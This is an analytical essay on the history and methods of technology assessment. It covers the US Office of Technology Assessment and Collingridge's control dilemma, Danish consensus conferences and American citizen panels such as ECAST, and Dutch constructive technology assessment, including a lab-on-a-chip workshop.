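# Technology assessment from the US Office of Technology Assessment to participatory, constructive and real-time methods

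## The control dilemma and how the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Technology assessment (TA) is the organised study of a technology's probable effects on society, to inform decisions about it. Emilio Daddario, a Democratic congressman from Connecticut, began promoting the idea in 1966. In 1972 the US Congress authorised the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the world's first agency to carry out such studies for a legislature. Congress closed it in 1995. European parliaments had founded about a dozen similar offices by 2010. Scholars in Europe and North America also changed the method, some by bringing in lay citizens and others by moving assessment into the design of technologies or running it alongside laboratory research.

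No single definition of technology assessment has won general acceptance, according to the Congressional Research Service's history *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). The usual starting point is the office's founding law, the U.S. Congress's *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, which defines the office's basic function as providing "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of applications of technology. The Act covers physical, biological, economic, social and political effects. It also requires the office to identify cause and effect where possible, compare other ways of reaching the same goal, and point out where the evidence is insufficient. Congress was to use the results as one factor in its decisions.

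### The dilemma of control

Seeking early indications of a technology's effects runs into a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people must know what the harms are while they can still change the technology, and Collingridge argued that this is seldom possible. Early on, designers can alter a technology easily, but nobody knows enough about its consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, changing course is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) quotes his line "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" in arguing for the regulation of AI.

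*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 people could easily have changed the car's design and use, but they could not foresee the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Today the harms are well known but hard to remove. The car has become entrenched because other technologies, investments and habits came to depend on it, so changing it now means changing them as well.

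Forecasts can speed up entrenchment. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), Genus and Stirling use electricity to illustrate what Collingridge called the hedging circle. Planners expect demand to grow and build large power stations just in case. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, so demand grows and the forecast looks sound.

Genus and Stirling criticise the many writers who cite the dilemma but engage little with the rest of Collingridge's argument, and who therefore often omit his answer to it. Collingridge thought it was futile to seek better forecasts for a young technology, because its developers decide under ignorance, meaning that they cannot list all the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. He advised choosing options whose errors are easy to correct: people can discover the mistake "quickly and cheaply", it does little damage while it lasts,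 and they can fix it quickly and at little expense. In practice this favours small units, short lead times, low fixed costs and little dependence on specialised infrastructure. His examples of the opposite included nuclear power, the space shuttle and large irrigation schemes.

Suppose a town must choose between two heating systems. Plan A is one central plant with pipes to every house. Plan B is forty small plants, which cost more in total because they lose the economies of scale. Suppose also that either plan would make people ill, that doctors would need two years to trace the cause, and that the illness would cost the town $5 million a year until engineers removed the fault.

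| | Plan A: one central plant | Plan B: forty small plants |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to build | $100 million | $115 million |
| Time to notice the fault | 2 years | 2 years |
| Time to correct it | 6 years | 1 year |
| Harm until then, at $5 million a year | $40 million | $15 million |
| Cost of the correction itself | $60 million | $10 million |
| Total cost of the error | $100 million | $25 million |

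Plan B costs $15 million more to build but reduces the cost of the mistake by $75 million. On average, it costs less if the chance of such a mistake is above 15/75, or one in five.

But the town cannot know whether the chance is one in five, and Croy criticizes the remedy on this ground. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it or of the damage it would do. Collingridge held that one can judge a system's flexibility without knowing what will go wrong, and that seems right for the heating plants, since forty small ones are easier to replace than one big one. But knowing this is not enough to decide how much extra the town should pay for the small ones. Croy concludes that the remedy needs at least some predictive accuracy, and that when time is short, as in the search for an AIDS cure, a less flexible course can be as reasonable.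 As a compromise, he proposes keeping some easily corrected options among those under development. His objection weakens as the price gap narrows, because if the two plans had cost the same, the town could have chosen Plan B without forecasting how likely a mistake was.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the tension between knowledge and control is real but less disabling than its starkest versions imply. A new technology often does harm through familiar mechanisms, such as a known pollutant from a new kind of engine, and regulators can then act without understanding the whole technology. Nuclear power, which Collingridge took to be the plainest case of his dilemma, has a far better safety record than people expected in the 1970s. The article attributes this to redundant safety systems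 and the small number of technically competent operators. Control has been harder where the mechanism of harm is new, the risk depends on how people respond to the technology, or the technology is diffuse and weakly defined.

### How a study ran

OTA worked on the knowledge side of the control dilemma, but its founders also had another motive. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited* (Kunkle, 1995) argues that the strongest reason for creating OTA was Congress's wish for technical advice independent of the executive branch. In the disputes over supersonic airliners and antiballistic missiles, members had depended on experts from the agencies whose programmes they were meant to judge. The Republican Charles Mosher said in the 1972 debate that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned".

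The idea had opponents from the start. Industry leaders feared "technology arrestment". The economist Larry Ruff told Daddario's subcommittee that human societies are too complex for any committee to trace a technology's effects, and that Congress would do better to charge polluters a fee. But Resources' *The Genie in the Bottle*, a commentary on the new Act, compared assessment to a throttle as well as a brake, because private firms may neglect a useful technology when they cannot keep the gains for long.

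Daddario insisted that the office would regulate nothing, and he and his allies came to present it mainly as a source of information. Kunkle thinks this shaped OTA's whole later history, in which it answered requests from Congress and never became the independent early-warning system originally conceived. Collingridge's argument implies that this was a limitation, because a committee is likely to ask about a technology only once it has become a legislative problem, when it may no longer be easy to change.

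A study began with informal talks between OTA and committee staff. The chair of a congressional committee then made the formal request, either on their own behalf or on behalf of the senior minority-party member or a majority of the committee. OTA's governing board could also request a study, as could OTA's director in consultation with the board. OTA staff checked whether they had the resources, whether they could say anything useful, and whether interest in the subject was broad and bipartisan. If so, the director sent a proposal to the board.

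The Technology Assessment Board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, with OTA's director as a non-voting member. The chair alternated between the two houses. The board had subpoena power but never used it, according to Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, an interview with Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA. By the 1980s, many board members also chaired standing committees.

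Once the board approved a proposal, OTA appointed an advisory panel of experts and stakeholders, such as firms or campaign groups with a recognised interest in the decision. The panel met two or three times. Its members suggested approaches and criticised drafts, but according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Assessment Process*, nobody tried to bring them to a consensus. Blair (1994), in *Technology Assessment*, explains that Congress would probably not have asked for the study if a consensus had been available.

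A small project team did the research and writing. It hired contractors for case studies and the larger analytical tasks, and held workshops with other experts and stakeholders. The draft then went to reviewers inside and outside the office, often as many as a hundred by Blair's account. The finished report laid out options for Congress with the probable consequences of each, but seldom recommended a course of action.

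The board had to authorise the release of a report, and its vote certified only that the staff had followed the process and heard the relevant interests. Blair describes a board member who voted to release a study of the textile industry and the next day put out a press release attacking some of the options in it. Colleagues thought this hypocritical, but Blair disagreed because the vote was about the quality of the work, while the press release was about the interests of the member's constituents. The requesting committee got the report first, every member of Congress got a summary, and then OTA published the report.

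OTA produced about 750 products over its life, including background papers, technical memoranda and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. Congress capped its staff at 143 from fiscal 1985, though temporary appointments brought the working total to about 200. Its budget rose from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995. Blair put the direct cost of a typical assessment at around $500,000 and said indirect costs were often substantial.

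### The critics and the replies

The most common complaint about OTA, even among its supporters, was that it was too slow. A typical assessment took 18 to 24 months. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Committee on Science, wrote in 2001 that reports had too often arrived well after Congress had decided. Defenders answered that committees did not have to wait for the final report, because OTA staff briefed them, testified and wrote shorter papers along the way. Rush Holt, a physicist and House member, added in 2006 that many of the reports were still useful.

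OTA's own staff partly agreed with the critics. *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), an internal review by five employees, examined 18 reports and collected the views of past and present congressional staff from both parties. The congressional staff rated the reports well on objectivity, with some lapses, and lower on timeliness and readability. Eight of the 18 reports had no index. Because an internal review might be expected to flatter the agency, its criticisms of timeliness and readability are more believable.

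The charge of duplication predated the office, as some members of Congress had wanted in the early 1970s to give the work to existing agencies. Senator Jim Sasser, who chaired the subcommittee that set OTA's budget, said in 1979 that colleagues kept raising the point with him. Defenders replied that the agencies did different work. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* says that the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government for Congress, mainly evaluated existing programmes, while the Congressional Research Service supplied quick information on bills. OTA did the longer and more technical studies. The National Academies, the national scientific societies that advise the government, also produced long reports, but Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out in 2006 that their panels generally aim at a consensus recommendation,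 whereas many members want a trustworthy list of options and would rather decide for themselves. The defenders had the better case on duplication, but their argument does not prove that nobody else could have learned to do OTA's work, which was the claim that mattered in 1995.

Accusations of bias centred on missile defence. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a review that praised OTA's independence and quality controls but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. Heritage reported that experts from the Initiative's office and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory disputed the technical accuracy of OTA's study. OTA's director, Jack Gibbons, sent the study to three reviewers, who commended it and advised against withdrawing it, but Heritage thought all three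 were unsympathetic to missile defence. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms still called OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted". Holt responded in 2016 that the technology would not work as its backers claimed and that OTA had said so.

Outsiders would find this kind of dispute hard to settle because each side chose its own experts. The 1993 interviews suggest that most users did not think OTA was generally biased. But one party had dominated Congress for most of the time OTA existed, so the other had reason to wonder whether the office was mainly answering its opponents' questions.

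Richard Sclove, an advocate of citizen participation, made the subtler objection in *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010) that OTA gave the impression that policy analysis can be objective. Someone has to decide which effects to study, which options to include and what counts as a disadvantage, and those choices rest on values that the reports left implicit. Sclove also found the reports uneven on ethical and social consequences and weak on effects that arise when several technologies interact. OTA's mixed panels and its refusal to make recommendations partly answer the objection about values, since they put rival judgements in front of the reader, but they leave open who framed the question.

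Sclove's last complaint was that OTA never developed a way to draw out the informed views of laypeople. Former staff dispute this. One called the charge "outrageous" and the process "nothing if not participatory", and the office counted nearly 5,000 outside panellists and workshop participants a year. Much of the disagreement is about who counts as the public. Fred Wood, another former staff member, called public participation a bedrock principle of OTA's work, but he meant participation by representatives of organised stakeholder groups. Sclove means lay citizens, who are neither experts nor representatives of an interest, and there is a separate argument for including them.

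Congress considered reserving seats for the public on the governing board of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) but decided against it. OTA's *Public Participation and Technology Assessment*, a survey of the legislative history, traces the change through successive bills. In 1967, all five appointed members were to come from the public. A 1970 bill had seven public members out of 13, and the 1971 bills had four out of 11. The final Act put none on the board and instead provided for an advisory council with ten public members, who had to be eminent in science or engineering or otherwise qualified by experience. Daddario, by then OTA's first director, conceded in 1977 that Congress had invented the council in "a hurried effort" and left its role ill-defined.

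### Closure and what passed to the Government Accountability Office

Republicans took control of both houses in January 1995 after promising to shrink the federal government, and Congress itself was an obvious place to start. Ron Packard, who managed Congress's funding bill in the House, told members that he had found "serious duplication" and called closing OTA "legislative rightsizing". He also said that OTA had done a good job and employed solid professionals. His committee argued that the Congressional Research Service or GAO could take over any function worth keeping, and that the National Academies, universities and private institutions could fill the gaps.

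Amo Houghton, a Republican who supported OTA, proposed an amendment to save its work by moving it into the Congressional Research Service, cutting 50 of 190 jobs and reducing the budget from $22 million to $15 million. The Congressional Research Service writes that the amendment did not pass, but the Senate Appropriations Committee wrote at the time that the House had adopted a transfer of this kind. The committee opposed the transfer, arguing that the two bodies differed so much in purpose, method and governance that a merger would harm the Research Service. This argument undercut the House's claim of duplication, but the committee's opposition also closed off the compromise. In the Senate, Daniel Inouye argued for keeping OTA as it was. He said that GAO's staff were auditors and accountants, and that the other support agencies were already busy and faced cuts of their own.

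The House view prevailed. Congress appropriated $3.6 million to close the office, and the money ran out in February 1996. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so OTA still exists in law without staff or funds. Its supporters have tried several times to revive it, including with a bill in 2026.

The substitutes that Packard had named were slow to appear. Congress briefly turned to the National Academies more often, then returned to its earlier level of use. GAO, renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004, did its first technology assessment in 2002, a pilot on biometrics for border control with up to $500,000 from its own budget. Thirty-five outside experts advised on the technology and its implications for privacy and civil liberties. Congress set aside $2.5 million for such work in fiscal 2008, but it directed GAO through committee reports and never gave the agency statutory authority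 for technology assessment. GAO published 16 assessments between 2002 and 2019, fewer than one a year. In 2019, at Congress's direction, it created a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, initially with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140.

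## Bringing lay citizens into technology assessment

In participatory technology assessment (pTA), lay citizens study a technology, question experts about it and give their own judgement. The Danish Board of Technology, which advised Denmark's parliament, held its first consensus conference in 1987, while OTA was still operating, and organisers in at least 16 other countries have since adapted the method. As Guston recounts in *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel* (1998), the Danes took the format from the US National Institutes of Health, which began gathering medical experts in 1977 to settle a dispute over breast cancer screening. The Danes replaced the experts on the panel with members of the public.

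### Why ask lay citizens

Sclove's 2010 report makes the fullest American case for pTA, but Sclove is not neutral. He started the first US consensus conference, advised the organisers of the 2009 global exercise World Wide Views, and used the report to propose a new network to run more such projects.

OTA had always consulted stakeholders, so Sclove needs to show what stakeholders miss. He imagines OTA studying air conditioning, window screens, private cars and streets without pavements before they spread through American suburbs. The consumer group on the advisory panel would have asked about price and safety, the union about jobs, the environmentalists about air pollution and the estate agents about zoning. Nobody would have had a reason to mention that neighbours might stop talking to each other, because no organisation exists to defend contact between neighbours. The example is good,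 but it benefits from hindsight, since lay citizens of the time might not have seen the change coming either.

One argument for including lay citizens is that they have a right to a say. Sclove thinks they deserve "direct participation or effective representation" in decisions about new technologies, because these change everyone's life and everyone pays for them through taxes and purchases. But citizens already elect representatives, and hardly any citizens will ever sit on a panel. Sclove replies that legislators cannot know what their constituents would think of a technology that does not exist yet, and that at hearings they mostly hear from experts and organised interests. Both points seem right, but they show that a panel would be useful to legislators, not that citizens have a right to one.

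Fixdal (1997), in *Consensus conferences as ‘extended peer groups’*, also notes that it is unclear how to define the affected public. It might be the people along the route of a pipeline, but for genetic engineering it could be almost anyone, including people abroad and people not yet born. A panel of fifteen cannot exercise a right on behalf of them all. When some members of Congress worried that panels would usurp their authority, Sclove answered that panels only advise. This should reassure the members, but it leaves citizens with only a modest right, because legislators may ignore their advice.

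The argument from knowledge is stronger, although its most famous example does not quite fit. In the 1970s the Canadian judge Thomas Berger led an inquiry into a proposed gas pipeline through the northern wilderness. His staff travelled 17,000 miles to 35 remote towns and settlements and recorded testimony from nearly 1,000 Inuit and Indian residents. Hunters' accounts improved the analysis of oil spills and of how ice scours the seabed, and the inquiry helped persuade the government to choose another route. But the hunters knew the ice from working on it and had a great deal to lose, whereas the organisers of a consensus conference look for people with no special knowledge of the topic and no particular interest in it. Berger's success is therefore weak evidence of what such a panel would contribute.

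These panels can more plausibly add attention to values. Sclove compares OTA's 1988 report on mapping the human genome with a Danish lay panel's report on the same subject a year later. OTA gave social and ethical questions one 11-page chapter in a 218-page report and carried nothing of substance from it into the summary, which was generally all that members of Congress read. The Danish panel opened with those questions, and 14 of its 15 members wanted a law that would, in most circumstances, ban screening foetuses for traits such as colour-blindness. Sclove admits that the comparison involves his own judgement and that OTA's report had much more technical depth.

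Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, offers evidence that depends less on an advocate's choice of examples. At a 2003 Danish conference on environmental economics, lay citizens pressed economists to justify their shared value judgements, which the economists did poorly. A committee of economists would have had little reason to question those judgements.

The third argument is that early participation prevents conflict later. Sclove reports that the biotechnology company Novo Nordisk re-evaluated its research strategy in the early 1990s after a Danish panel deplored engineering animals to withstand factory farming but endorsed genetic engineering to help treat incurable diseases. He also cites a 1991 European Commission study, which found that Danes were more likely than other Europeans to understand and support their own country's biotechnology policy. By the early 1990s the Board had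 subsidised more than 600 local debates on the subject. But Danes may have already trusted their government more, and a comparison between countries cannot separate the effect of that trust from the effect of participation.

Verma, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development*, review research on why people oppose energy projects. They find that people object to effects on their health, landscape or livelihood, or distrust how developers and officials chose the site, and that ignorance is rarely the cause. This is a good reason to consult the communities that will live beside a plant, but a weaker one to convene a panel of disinterested citizens, since the future neighbours will not have taken part and may not care what the panel concluded.

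### How a consensus conference works

The Danish Board chose topics that were socially contentious and due to come before parliament. It looked for topics of intermediate scope, broader than the toxicity of one chemical but narrower than a national environmental strategy. It then appointed a steering committee, which might include an academic scientist, an industry researcher, a trade unionist, someone from a public interest group and one of the Board's project managers. Stakeholders could sit on this committee or testify as experts, but not join the lay panel.

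The Board recruited the panel by advertising in newspapers or writing to a random sample of 2,000 people. Those interested sent a one-page letter about themselves and their reasons for taking part. From the 100 to 200 replies, the Board chose about 15 people who roughly reflected the Danish population. They included office and factory workers, homemakers and garbage collectors as well as graduates.

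If 2,000 invitations bring 100 to 200 replies, at least nine in ten people did not reply. The Board could balance the panel by age or occupation, but it could not include people who were unwilling to give up their weekends. A self-selected panel can still notice a question the experts overlooked, but readers of its report should not treat its vote as an estimate of public opinion.

The panel met for two preparatory weekends. At the first, a neutral facilitator led a discussion of a background paper that the Board had commissioned and the steering committee had checked. The panel also began drafting questions, which the Board used to choose the experts. At the second, the panel read more and refined its questions. The Board then asked the experts to prepare short answers in plain language.

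The public forum lasted four days and took place in the parliament building:

1. Each expert spoke for 20 to 30 minutes and took questions.
2. The panel cross-examined the experts together in public. The experts then left, and the panel began writing.
3. The panel finished its report, setting out what it agreed on and where it still disagreed.
4. The experts corrected factual errors but could not comment on anything else, and the panel presented the report to the press.

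The 1992 conference on genetically engineered animals shows what such a report could contain. The panel feared that patents would encourage people to treat animals as mere objects, and that this might eventually affect how people treated one another. It warned that engineered animals released into the wild could displace wild species or pass on unwanted traits. But it saw no appreciable ecological danger in keeping engineered cows in fenced fields, and it supported freezing animal sperm and eggs to preserve biodiversity. A poll asking whether people were for or against genetic engineering would not have recorded these distinctions.

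The organisers had a good deal of power over the result because they chose the topic, the background paper and the witnesses. The panel's main protection was that it wrote the questions. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compares two 1998 conferences, a Swiss one on electricity and a French one on genetically modified food, and concludes that how democratic such an event is depends heavily on how the issue is first framed.

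Sclove credits the Danish conferences of the late 1980s with several decisions by parliament, which limited the use of genetic screening in hiring and insurance, kept genetically modified animals out of the government's first biotechnology research programme, and banned the irradiation of food other than dry spices. Parliament might have done some of this anyway. The most systematic evidence comes from *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (1998), for which Joss surveyed and interviewed members of the Danish parliament. Sclove reports that the members Joss interviewed were generally appreciative, and that several took conference reports down from their office shelves to show him. This suggests that politicians read the reports, but it doesn't show how often they voted differently as a result.

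### The American trials and World Wide Views

The first US consensus conference, on telecommunications and the future of democracy, took place near Boston in April 1997. Student volunteers called about 1,000 random telephone numbers and found 125 possible participants, nine of whom joined the 15-person panel. The other six came through posters and community groups. The organisers acknowledged that the panellists were probably more civic-minded than average.

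Guston and his graduate students interviewed 37 people seven to nine months later, including 14 of the 15 panellists and most of the experts. None of them could name any effect on a law, a budget or a regulation. The panel had no client in government, its topic was very broad, and Congress had rewritten telecommunications law the year before. The panellists had also chosen to avoid the issues then awaiting a decision. Many of those involved had seen the event mainly as a test of whether the method would work in America.

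The panel had more effect on the participants themselves. Nine of the 14 panellists said they had learned something about telecommunications, and all 14 had followed the subject since. Twelve thought such panels could rebuild trust between citizens and government, some only if the government listened, but only four felt better able to influence policy. Of the 20 experts and organisers interviewed, 11 said they had learned something about citizen participation and three said they had learned something about telecommunications. These results rely on people's recollections and have no comparison group, so the findings about learning are less secure than the finding that the panel had no effect on policy.

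One organiser was convinced that there was no evidence that computers improved learning in schools, and was disappointed that the panel still wanted to wire every school. Guston wonders whether the panel had missed the evidence or was applying a different test of what made the spending worthwhile. The organisers had also dropped the joint cross-examination, one of the panel's tools for dealing with disputed evidence, because they could not afford to keep all the experts until the second day. Sclove, in *Telecommunications and the future of democracy*, called this unfortunate, because cross-examination lets a panel play the experts off against one another.

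The National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008 brought together 74 people at six sites across the United States to consider technologies for enhancing human abilities. They read a 61-page background document, met in person at the beginning and end of the month, and held nine two-hour online sessions in between. The share who expected the benefits of enhancement to exceed the risks fell from 82 to 66 percent, a drop of about a dozen people. Groups at five of the six sites gave treating disease a higher priority than enhancement. A before-and-after survey cannot show whether the discussion or the background document changed people's minds, but the result counts against the idea that deliberation wins support for a technology.

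Philbrick and Barandiaran (2009), in *The National Citizens' Technology Forum*, call the exercise a proof of concept because it showed that organisers could run a consensus conference across three time zones. There is little evidence that it affected policy. The organisers briefed Congress, and Sclove sees signs that the forum may have influenced wording on public deliberation in a 2009 Senate nanotechnology bill.

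World Wide Views on Global Warming was larger still. On 26 September 2009, about 4,000 people at 44 sites in 38 countries spent a day discussing climate policy, using the same information and voting on the same questions. Of the participants, 89 percent wanted rich countries to cut emissions to at least 25 to 40 percent below 1990 levels by 2020. The Danish Board, which coordinated the project, passed the results to delegations preparing for that December's United Nations summit in Copenhagen. By mid-November, the Board itself reported that ministries in eight countries were taking the results seriously, but it named no government that had changed its position.

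Costs varied widely. The figures below come from Sclove and Guston, in the prices of the time.

| Exercise | Lay participants | Time | Total cost | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First US consensus conference, 1997 | 15 | 7 days | $64,000 | $4,300 |
| Typical European consensus conference | 16 | 7–8 days | $290,000 | $18,000 |
| National Citizens' Technology Forum, 2008 | 74 | 6 days and 18 hours online | $500,000 | $6,700 |
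| World Wide Views, 2009 | about 4,000 | 1 day | $3.5 million | $900 |

A consensus conference costs no more than a typical OTA study, and often less. But it produces less, because the panel relies on existing expert research. World Wide Views cost little per person because each participant gave one day and mostly chose between answers the organisers had written.

### ECAST and the asteroid mission

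The network that Sclove proposed in 2010 became Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology (ECAST), a group of universities, science museums and policy institutes. *Designing Participatory Technology Assessments* (Kaplan, Farooque and colleagues, 2021), written by members of the network, describes its first decade. ECAST held 40 deliberations in 18 US cities with about 2,100 participants, and gradually settled on a three-phase method.

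The first is problem framing, in which groups of 15 to 20 citizens discuss their hopes and concerns with very little briefing, and only afterwards hear what specialists worry about. For driverless cars, the organisers began by asking about transport in general. Experts and stakeholders then use the citizens' answers to help design the main event. This is a better way to frame the problem than in Denmark, where the panel started from an expert paper, but ECAST still decides what goes into the final materials.

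The deliberation lasts a day and involves 80 to 100 people, usually paid $100 each. ECAST aims for a diverse group but does not claim a statistically representative one, and it limits how many participants work or campaign on the topic. Participants get an information packet two weeks ahead. On the day, they sit at tables of six to eight with a neutral facilitator, watch short videos, discuss each theme and record their choices and reasons.

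In the last phase, results and integration, researchers analyse the votes and the written reasons. They take early findings to a workshop of experts and stakeholders, who suggest what to examine further. The researchers then brief the decision-makers.

ECAST's best-documented effect came from an earlier version of its method, which lacked the citizen focus groups and results workshop added later. In 2014 NASA was choosing between two ways of capturing an asteroid. ECAST put the choice to 186 people in two cities, who almost unanimously preferred the option that would also develop technology for reaching Mars and for defending the Earth against asteroids. NASA chose that option. Kaplan and colleagues say that the agency considered the citizens' views but also based its decision on many technical factors, so it might have chosen the same way without the citizens' input. Better evidence of their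 influence came in 2018, when a NASA official said publicly that the participants' emphasis on planetary defence, which had not been a NASA priority at the time, had influenced the agency's creation of an office for it.

NASA had helped to design the exercise, and Kaplan and colleagues concede that the agency's priorities narrowed the questions. Harvard scientists planning a field experiment on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight also asked ECAST for a deliberation on their proposal. The network was wary of helping to win acceptance for a contested project, so it found separate funding and asked the broader question of how to govern such research, including whether to do it at all. This deliberation was more independent than the NASA exercise, but ECAST could not trace any effect on a decision. Some planning authorities used the results of ECAST's deliberations on local resilience to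 climate hazards, but many did not.

ECAST's experience also weakens one of Sclove's arguments for participatory projects, that they take much less time than an OTA report. He estimated 2 to 12 months, but ECAST's projects take between 18 months and three years.

### Europe and the United States after 1995

Technology assessment flourished in Europe after OTA closed in the United States. In his boldest claim, Sclove calls this contrast "something of a natural experiment" on whether assessment makes a difference, and he concludes that it does. European countries went on to plan for climate change, promote green industries, treat genetically modified food more cautiously and regulate chemicals in groups rather than one at a time. He argues that assessment, including pTA, played a role in all of these.

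A natural experiment needs two groups that are alike except for the thing under test, but Europe and the United States differed in their party systems, laws and attitudes to risk well before 1995. The timing also weakens the comparison, since Denmark's restrictions on genetic technology date from the late 1980s, when OTA was at full strength. Sclove's supporting note cites conversations with the director of the Danish Board and a report by a European expert group. These may be good sources on what the assessment offices did, but they cannot show what Europe would have done without those offices.

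Dryzek and Tucker, in *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, compared consensus conferences on genetically modified food in Denmark, France and the United States. Although the topic and basic method were the same, they found that the potential of such panels differed greatly between political systems. Denmark's panels fitted its existing habit of drawing outside groups into policymaking. That political culture could have produced both the influential panels and the cautious policies that Sclove attributes to them.

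Sclove also believed that public participation would help an assessment office survive. He argued that OTA closed partly because it had never built a broad constituency that wanted to keep it. The Danish Board did much more to build one, and by 1995 about 35 percent of Danes knew of its consensus conferences. Even so, it did not remain a parliamentary agency. Participedia, an online catalogue of participatory projects, lists it as the Danish Board of Technology Foundation, a non-governmental organisation.

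## Assessing a technology while it is being designed

Constructive technology assessment (CTA) is aimed at the engineers designing a technology, whereas a consensus conference advises politicians, usually about a technology that engineers have already developed. The organisers of CTA bring users, citizens and other affected people into the design work while the designers can still change the product. Dutch scholars and officials developed the approach in the 1980s. In 2002 two American scholars proposed real-time technology assessment (RTTA), which starts even earlier, in the research laboratory.

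### Constructive assessment in the Netherlands

In 1984 the Dutch government called for TA that would help people work out what they needed from new technologies, as well as predicting the effects. Two years later it founded the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment (NOTA), which sponsored much of the early thinking about CTA. *Constructive Technology Assessment*, the opening chapter of *Managing Technology in Society* (Rip, Schot and Misa, 1995), presented the approach as a new paradigm.

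The case for CTA starts with how modern societies divide the work. According to Schot's encyclopedia entry *Constructive Technology Assessment*, laboratories invent without having to think about social effects, and regulators later try to limit the damage. Schot thinks this fails because many of the effects originate in the design. Designers make assumptions, which scholars of technology call a script, about who will use a product, which rules and infrastructure will exist, and who will be responsible for what. For example, an engineer designing a home blood test might assume that patients can cope with a bad result alone at night. A nurse could question this at the first design meeting, but once the test is on sale, correcting the mistake means redesigning the test or restricting it.

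CTA therefore widens both who takes part in design and what they consider. Schot (2001), in *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development*, offers three criteria for judging whether it has worked. The first is anticipation, which has to be a regular activity because new effects keep appearing. The second is reflexivity, meaning that participants treat technical and social choices as one process. The third is social learning, which includes questioning what users want as well as finding it out. For instance, early telephone companies tried to discourage customers from chatting and only later realised that chat was a market.

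A lively public meeting can still fail by these criteria. In 1995 residents of Groningen held four workshops on the city's traffic congestion and came up with several feasible schemes, but the designers of the traffic system were not there. Schot's view of participation seems to have shifted. In 2001 he wrote that CTA embraces broadening "as an end in itself", whereas in his encyclopedia entry he says that broader is better only where it makes room for anticipation, reflexivity and learning. The second position is easier to defend because it gives an evaluator something to check besides who attended.

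### Tools, strategies and early results

*Real-time technology assessment* (Guston and Sarewitz, 2002) identifies three main tools of constructive technology assessment (CTA). Organisers map the stakeholders and recent technical trends to see who could influence a design and where it is heading. Developers run early, controlled experiments so that unexpected effects appear while people can still correct them. They also talk with the public so that demand helps shape the product.

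Schot and Rip (1997), in *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, describe three general strategies for putting CTA into practice:

- **Technology forcing.** A government sets a social goal, such as a limit on pollutants in car exhaust, and developers have to find a way to meet it.
- **Strategic niche management.** Developers and users try out a technology in a protected setting until it can compete in the open market. Experiments with electric vehicles are the usual example.
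- **Loci for alignment.** Organisers create forums where developers, users and regulators can meet and adjust their plans to one another.

These strategies address the control dilemma to different degrees. A government can limit a pollutant only once it suspects that the pollutant is harmful, so technology forcing tends to come late. Niche management is closest to Collingridge's advice, because a mistake in a small trial is easy to correct. Forums can start earliest, but they rely on what the participants can imagine.

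The Dutch record was mixed. NOTA ran the PRISMA project to encourage firms to adopt cleaner technologies. Some firms began to consider the environment during design, and ministries shifted their attention from filtering pollution to preventing it. But Schot reports that PRISMA increasingly favoured small, easily adopted fixes, and that more radical designs, which would have required discussions with users and environmental groups, did not appear. NOTA was told in a 1992 evaluation to concentrate on parliament and public debate. It was renamed the Rathenau Institute and turned mainly to participatory TA.

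A project on meat substitutes, part of a sustainable technology programme that the Dutch government began in 1993, came closer to the ideal. Firms, universities, supermarkets, consumer organisations and environmental groups met three times to discuss what new protein foods would have to be like. The developers learned that they had paid too little attention to taste and texture, and they redirected their research. Several firms and universities then started new research programmes. The project therefore affected design, though good market research might have produced the same advice about taste. The participants never discussed the values people attach to food, and CTA did not continue into the later research.

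### A workshop on laboratories the size of a chip

*Intervening in emerging nanotechnologies* (van Merkerk, 2007) gives the most detailed account of a CTA exercise. The exercise concerned the lab-on-a-chip, a device with tiny fluid channels that can analyse a sample such as a drop of blood. A doctor might use one to test a patient on the spot instead of sending the blood to a hospital laboratory. Van Merkerk designed the exercise and ran it in the Netherlands between May 2005 and February 2006.

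Van Merkerk first sent each participant two three-page texts, one on the history of the field and one on the science, so that an insurer and a chemist would start with some common knowledge. He then interviewed each participant individually for one to two hours about technical, economic, political and cultural factors, and helped them write a scenario of how the technology might develop. He compared the 54 resulting scenarios to find the points on which people disagreed most, and put these on a list of ten issues for discussion.

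On 1 February 2006, thirteen people from research, business, health care, insurance, government and venture capital met in Utrecht for an afternoon. Each sat at a computer and had three votes for the issues they most wanted to discuss. The likely market in 2010 came first with eight votes, and the desirability of self-testing got five. Privacy and the availability of genetic information got none.

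In the second round, participants proposed their own topics. They complained that the health care market was hard to understand, and asked who would develop socially beneficial applications that no company was pursuing. Someone suggested small coalitions to develop, use and finance experiments. The group then spent ten minutes listing more than fifty possible applications, each with a place where people would use it. Finally, they scored their favourites from zero to ten for feasibility and desirability and discussed the results, without having to agree on a plan.

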